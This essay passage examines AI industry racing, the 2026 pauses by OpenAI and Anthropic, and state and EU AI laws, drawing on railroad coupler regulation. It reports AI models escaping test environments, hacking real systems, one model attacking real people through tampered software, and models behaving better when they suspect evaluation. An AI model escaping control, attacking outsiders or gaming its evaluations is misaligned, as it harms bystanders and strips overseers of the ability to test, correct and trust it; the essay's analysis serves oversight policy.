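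Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety practices, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the race therefore does more harm than good, because even the best current practice is far from adequate and everyone approaches dangerous capabilities sooner. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei doesn't claim that competition is enough either. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and the second essay mostly proposes legislation.

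Rinehart (2026), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has already done more good than its critics admit. In Rinehart's view, the pressure to release new models has also pushed companies to build better alignment tools. The main example is Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic. It tests a model in realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, flattery, sabotage and other bad behaviour, and a separate model scores the results. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even as the models became more capable. Rinehart treats xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an exception.

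An automated audit lowers c, because a developer can find in hours a problem that might have taken testers weeks. It also gives researchers a number to improve. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment at Anthropic, calling it "an alignment metric to hill-climb on".

But falling scores don't show that competition caused the improvement. xAI faced the same rivals and customers as the other three, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps what its owner and staff care about. If so, the scores reflect conscience as much as market pressure. Flattery and deception also annoy customers, and these are the errors that Tsoy's model predicts a competitive market will reduce.

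A score can also stop measuring what researchers care about when they try to improve it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on cases like those in one test of misbehaviour, and the models did better on that test but not on separate audits. Other training, such as teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, carried over much better. Rinehart also sees no guarantee that scores will keep falling as capabilities rise. A few months after Rinehart's article appeared, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got out of their test environments, and some hacked real systems while trying to finish a task.

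### A model of when to release

Drawing on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, Rinehart argues that people discover what is safe by building and testing things, so stopping gives up knowledge as well as progress. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's model of two competing developers includes both what is learned from early release and the temptation to rush.

Two firms have similar AI products with the same possible flaw, and there is a 40 percent chance that both are unsafe. Each firm can release now or spend one period testing. If the products are safe, the whole market earns 100 per period. An unsafe product earns nothing and costs 200 in liability, which the firms share if both have released it. Any firm that released it then withdraws it. Suppose for now that testing always finds the flaw.

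If both firms wait, each has a 60 percent chance of earning 50 in the second period, which is worth 30. If both release now, they expect to lose 20 between them in the first period, so each gets −10 + 30 = 20. If only one releases, it bears the whole first-period loss but keeps most of the market afterwards. How much it keeps decides what happens:

| Early firm's later market share | Both wait | Both release now | One releases now | Its rival, which waited |
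|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 each | 20 each | 34 | 6 |
| 70% | 30 each | 20 each | 22 | 18 |
| 60% | 30 each | 20 each | 16 | 24 |

With a 90 percent share at stake, each firm does better by releasing now whatever the other does, so both release and get 20 instead of 30. With 70 percent, a firm does better by waiting if its rival waits, but if its rival releases, it does better by releasing too, which gets it 20 instead of 18. Choi and colleagues attribute the race in this case to the fear of missing out. A credible promise to wait would be enough to prevent it. With 60 percent, both firms wait without any promise.

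Now suppose that testing misses 16 percent of unsafe products and the early firm keeps 60 percent. If both firms wait, each gets only about 18, because some unsafe products get through. If both release now, each gets 20, because real use reveals the flaw for certain. If only one releases, it gets 16, while its rival can watch what happens and get 24. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait even though both would gain more by releasing now.

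The wait is too long only from the firms' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would do great harm to society, it is usually best for nobody to release in the first period. Firms that wait for a rival to go first might then protect the public without intending to.

The model predicts more racing when the early firm gains a bigger advantage and when the firms' technologies are more alike, because similar products are more likely to both be safe and then compete. This slightly weakens the case for a race to the top, since spreading one developer's methods to the others may make their technologies more alike. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the firms go from racing to waiting longer than is best for their joint profits, and finally to waiting when that is also best for those profits. A race is therefore more likely when the danger looks moderate than when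 it looks extreme.

Choi and colleagues also conclude that a single firm should be liable for less than the full harm, because it doesn't collect the full benefit. If customers gain as much from a safe product as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half the damage.

The model's most important simplification is its assumption that a firm can stop the damage from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. This works for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but may not work for an AI model that thieves have copied or that has spread to other computers. The case for early release would then be much weaker.

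### The pauses of 2026

Employees of AI developers seem to recognise the race in this model. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that automation. Yet within five months, the two leading American developers had each slowed some of their own work.

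On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on Astra, an upcoming model, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18, it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). By October, it had built offline training environments, had its strongest models attack them, and was resuming frontier training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

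This is real restraint, but OpenAI was responding to its own accident, which had affected another company. The large railroads similarly added about a thousand bearing detectors soon after the East Palestine derailment. An accident makes a danger vivid to managers and raises the expected cost of the next one.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. Anthropic had planned to start the main training of its next model in November but postponed it until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects that included alignment. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more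 than a few months apart; it would be half of a three-month lead.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model's estimate that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, and training can use whatever the researchers have learned when it starts in January.

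The two judgements are closer than they look. Amodei wanted time to protect the model and align it better, and six weeks of work by more than 100 extra people could help with that even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But the forecast suggests that Anthropic gave up little of its long-run progress. Investors didn't seem worried either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. They had fallen below $83 the week before and had already mostly recovered, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise.

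Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the 14 days after training it. The delay is meant to slow the process by which AI models help build better ones. Amodei proposes a delay of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every developer. Anthropic's voluntary delay is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition holds back a developer that wants to be careful.

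Even the longer wait would gain limited time, because researchers could carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If developers adopted a 60-to-90-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the expected delays are about two weeks and four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the same group's model, so this isn't independent confirmation. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

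Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Whether or not the danger is that great, a single company can't slow down much more without losing its place to a competitor. If only careful developers slow down, the least careful ones may take the lead, which could leave the world worse off than if nobody had slowed down.

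A shared limit would avoid this problem. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, but the proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping anywhere until others agree.

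To reach an agreement, developers would need a common measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to collaborate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Using it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions. AI developers haven't yet agreed on what to measure, whereas the railroads had agreed on a coupler six years before Congress required one.

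## What a law requiring alignment techniques would have to do

No American law specifies how AI developers must train their models. The main state laws require developers to write plans for managing the gravest risks, follow those plans and report serious incidents. The 1893 railroad act went further by setting a result that every coupler had to achieve, with a deadline and a fine, and by making it easier for injured workers to sue.

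### What current laws require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each of these larger companies must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it controls its own use of its models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control.

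The developer must follow its framework, and the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen (2025), a law firm. But the developer decides what goes in the framework and can change it to allow weaker safeguards, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A similar railroad law would have required each company to write its own coupler policy. The bill is a "very light-touch approach", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

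The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It takes effect in January 2027 and lets a new state office write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which even the smallest company with these duties earns in less than a day, and $3 million for later ones.

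Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming an alignment technique. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A code of practice published in 2025 gives developers one way to show they comply. It lists safeguards they can choose from, such as filtering a model's answers or training it to refuse some requests. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and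 fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

The state laws' threshold may already be out of date. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class once its training reaches 10²⁵ operations. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

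Set against the 1893 act, the current laws leave several parts missing:

| Part of the 1893 act | What it did on the railroads | What could do the same job for AI | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated result | Workers could couple cars without going between them | Models do not deceive their developers or evade control | No reliable test |
| Common standard | One coupler height | Shared tests and incident reports | Developers disagree about what to measure |
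| Date | January 1898, later August 1900 | Conditions to meet before release or internal use | Reports due at release |
| Inspection (added later) | Inspectors examined cars | Access to models, records and staff | EU evaluations, Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Liability | Workers no longer accepted the risk | A claim for victims when a developer breaks the law | None in New York's act |
| Right to refuse | Railroads could turn away cars without brakes | Cloud companies and customers refuse unsafe models | They already can, but can't tell which are unsafe |

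### A result that inspectors can check

People could see whether a railroad had followed the coupler rule. When two makes of automatic coupler would not lock together, the U.S. Supreme Court could tell that the railroad had defeated the law's purpose, because a man still had to go between the cars. Lawmakers could write an equally short rule for AI, such as that a model must not try to escape its developer's control, but there is no agreed test for whether a model would obey it.

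Developers mostly test for this by putting a model in an invented situation and watching what it does. The method fails if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "Alignment is not solved" and that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute found that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

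A model that considers that it may be in a test may still behave as it otherwise would. But suppose a badly aligned model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.4 percent of those runs. A far safer model that misbehaves in 0.4 percent of all tasks, real or test, would get the same score.

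Anthropic's own audit found that in 43 percent of transcripts, the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice it made, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The article criticises Anthropic for saying very little about how this changed the model's behaviour, or by how much, both of which an inspector would need to know.

Bad test results are more informative than good ones. In July 2026, during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm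 real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. A law could therefore forbid a release after a failed test, but it shouldn't treat a pass as proof of safety.

Inspectors could check some other safeguards more easily. A misuse filter is probably AI's closest equivalent to a coupler, because expert attackers can try to get past it and count how often they succeed. A law could set a maximum success rate and let developers choose how to meet it. Inspectors could also check whether a developer monitors all its training runs, which OpenAI was not doing when METR's testing began.

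The U.S. Congress provided no inspectors in the 1893 act, and several years after the deadline many railroad cars still had obvious faults.

### Rules for methods that may soon be out of date

A design rule for AI might require methods that researchers are about to replace. A 2023 law requiring training on human feedback, for example, would have mandated a technique that also teaches models to flatter. A performance rule would not necessarily be safer, as the early airbag test showed. Developers could train a model to pass the required test without making it behave better elsewhere.

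The best way around this is to require checks but let developers choose their training methods, so that they can adopt better ones. A law could make developers give outside testers full access for a minimum number of weeks, monitor their models during internal use, and stop when they find a specified kind of failure.

Lawmakers can also leave details to a regulator, as the U.S. Congress did in 1910 with railroad ladders and handholds. New York's new office could do something similar. But the car-safety agency has often taken years to finish a rule, and leading AI models become outdated in months.

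A safety case is more flexible than either kind of rule. It is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer could argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm and support this with tests of its abilities, provided the model doesn't hide what it can do. For a stronger model, the developer could argue that its safeguards would stop any attempt to do serious harm, and test this by hiring experts to attack them. If the safeguards might fail, the developer would have to show that the model would not make the attempt, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

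Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. Safety cases suit industries in which every installation is different, but they can become a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) investigated a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people. Its makers had recently completed a safety case that missed the danger, partly because the people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. A regulator that relies on safety cases needs staff who can find such mistakes and the power to reject inadequate cases.

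Audits serve the narrower purpose of checking whether a developer did what it said it would. How auditors are paid matters, as it did for steamboat inspectors, who lived on owners' fees until the 1852 act put them on salaries. New York's act follows the 1852 model by charging large developers to fund a public office. If a developer can choose its own auditor and replace one it dislikes, the arrangement is closer to the failed 1838 system of owner-paid fees.

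Large developers might also shape the rules to suit themselves. They know the most about the technology, and they could benefit from expensive audits that small competitors would find harder to afford. The $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York protects most small companies, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model.

A stronger protection is to prevent any company from owning what the law requires. Such ownership was a problem for the table-saw rule because of SawStop's patents. An AI law could require the owner of a mandatory safeguard to license it to competitors on fair terms.

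### Standards, deadlines and foreign competitors

Railroad couplers had to be at the same height to connect, but an AI model usually works regardless of which alignment techniques other companies use. AI developers need a common standard mainly so that a regulator can compare their test results and incident reports. Lawmakers could give developers a year to agree on a set of tests and have a regulator choose the tests if they failed, as Congress did with coupler height. Choosing tests would be harder than choosing a height, since many heights would have worked as long as every railroad used the same one.

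Government involvement would also reduce the antitrust risk. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint safety standard against any harm to competition. An agreement among competitors to delay new models is much riskier, because it limits what they sell.

Antitrust law restricts private agreements, but Congress can override it. Congress could order a delay itself or authorise developers to negotiate one under public supervision. A narrow authorisation would be best, because companies could use a broad one to fix prices or keep out new competitors.

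The railroads had more than seven years to fit couplers, counting extensions. An AI law with a deadline that long would mostly govern models that nobody has designed yet. Requiring developers to meet certain conditions before they release each model would make more sense than setting a deadline.

The conditions would also have to cover use inside the company, because a model could escape or sabotage safety research before any customer sees it. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA, requires large developers to send summaries of these internal risks to the state, normally every three months, but sets no level of risk at which they must stop.

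An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer at once, while the railroads had to convert more than a million cars. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Railroads needed legal permission to refuse cars without brakes because they generally had to accept other companies' traffic. Businesses can already refuse to buy an AI model, so giving them that right would add little. The coupler rule would be more useful to copy, since it made it illegal to haul a car without the required couplers, no matter who owned it. An AI law could forbid cloud companies from running a model, or other businesses from selling it, unless its developer had met the requirements.

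Such a rule would apply to foreign developers that want American customers, as car-safety standards apply to foreign carmakers. The New York State Senate's act already covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. At least for filters and testing, this is a good answer to the complaint that safety rules only help foreign competitors, because everyone selling in the same market would bear the cost.

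A US law would be a poor way to require long pauses. Foreign companies could keep training while American ones waited, and a model that escaped control abroad could do damage anywhere. A country could pause for about as long as its lead without falling behind, but a longer pause would need an international agreement.

### Two ways a rule can backfire

A sanction on careless developers can do more harm than good if the danger is small. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. A careful developer pays for safety work and moves at a speed of 1, while a careless one skips that work and moves faster. The careless developer may lose everything it has gained in a disaster. Suppose it moves at 1.5, as in most of the paper's examples, and the cost of safety work is tiny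 compared with the prize. We can then count each developer's gains in prizes per unit of time.

At a 50 percent risk of disaster, two careful developers earn 1 between them, while two careless ones expect 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so they do better if both take care. But if one takes care, the other expects 0.75 from rushing and winning the whole prize, compared with 0.5 from taking care and sharing it. Each is therefore tempted to rush, and a sanction for rushing can leave both better off.

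At a 20 percent risk, two careless developers earn 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A sanction that makes both take care would reduce their earnings by a sixth, to 1. At this speed, the sanction would raise their earnings only if the risk were above one in three.

Since regulators rarely know the risk in advance, Han and colleagues suggest letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and punishing only those who sign and then break it. Developers who sign take care only if their rival signs too. In simulations, most developers rushed when the risk was low and took care when it was higher. California and New York similarly punish a developer for breaking its own framework, but they require large developers to have one.

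The argument against general sanctions depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If outsiders also lost as much as the prize was worth, rushing at a 20 percent risk would be worth 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9 to everyone combined, and the sanction would be justified. An AI catastrophe could harm outsiders far more than that, so the argument applies mainly to rules about smaller dangers.

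A rule can also fail by applying to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general AI system and a second company that adapts it, perhaps for hospitals. Either can make the product safer, and a safer product earns more revenue for them to share. In a simple version, every point of safety earns 1, the companies split the revenue equally, and adding n points costs a company n²/100. Working out what each would do gives these results:

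| Rule | Points added by the developer | Points added by the hospital supplier | Total safety | Developer's profit | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Supplier's product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Developer must reach 50 and supplier 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

The rule in the second row requires less safety than the companies would have provided without it. But it guarantees that the supplier will bring the product up to 40, so the developer can stop paying for safety and still collect half the revenue. In this example, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 that applies only to the supplier makes the product less safe, but a minimum of 50 or more cannot.

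When a rule sets suitable minimum levels of safety for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Neither would do this much safety work voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the money that work brings in. The rule lets each company rely on the other to do its share. This may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

The model assumes that customers pay for safety and that a regulator can measure it, so it fits a hospital chatbot's mistakes better than the danger of an AI system escaping control. It is still a good argument against regulating only the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI. California and New York impose duties on developers, but neither sets a minimum level of safety.

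### Liability, insurance and disasters without a precedent

After 1893, a worker injured by illegal railroad equipment had a better claim against the company, and the courts later ruled that reasonable care was no defence. New York's AI act gives victims no new right to sue, though it leaves their existing rights unchanged. Lawmakers could make a developer that broke the law pay for any resulting harm, without proof of negligence. Developers could then look for the cheapest way to prevent each kind of harm, as railroads did after 1908. Victims would still have to prove which model had harmed them and how, whereas railroad workers seldom had difficulty proving this about a coupler.

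Liability also can't make a developer pay more than it owns, so a law might require insurance. The firm worth 1,000 in the earlier example would pay at most 10 on average for an expected harm of 100, but a fair premium for full cover would be 100. The firm would then gain from any safeguard that lowered its premium by more than the safeguard cost.

The insurer would have to know which safeguards work. Hartford learned this about boilers by insuring thousands of them, which mostly failed one at a time. AI failures may not be independent, because many businesses use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about ten claims a year and hardly ever more than twenty. If they all come from one shared flaw, it may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion at once.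 The average cost is $10 million a year either way, but with a shared flaw the insurer needs much larger reserves and learns almost nothing about which safeguards work before the first loss.

Regulators would have the same difficulty. Coupling railroad cars hurt thousands of trainmen a year, so injury counts could show within a few years whether the new couplers were helping. A regulator would need about 3,000 years without an AI catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 a year. Ten similar developers would need 300 years to accumulate that much experience, and their models would change long before then. The worst disaster might also leave nobody able to study it or correct the law.

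AI regulators therefore have to learn from near misses, but the incident-reporting laws in California and New York mostly cover cases where someone has died or been hurt. An exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The attack that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated would probably not have qualified under either law. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a report whenever a model gets out of its test environment or attacks a real system, even if no one is hurt.
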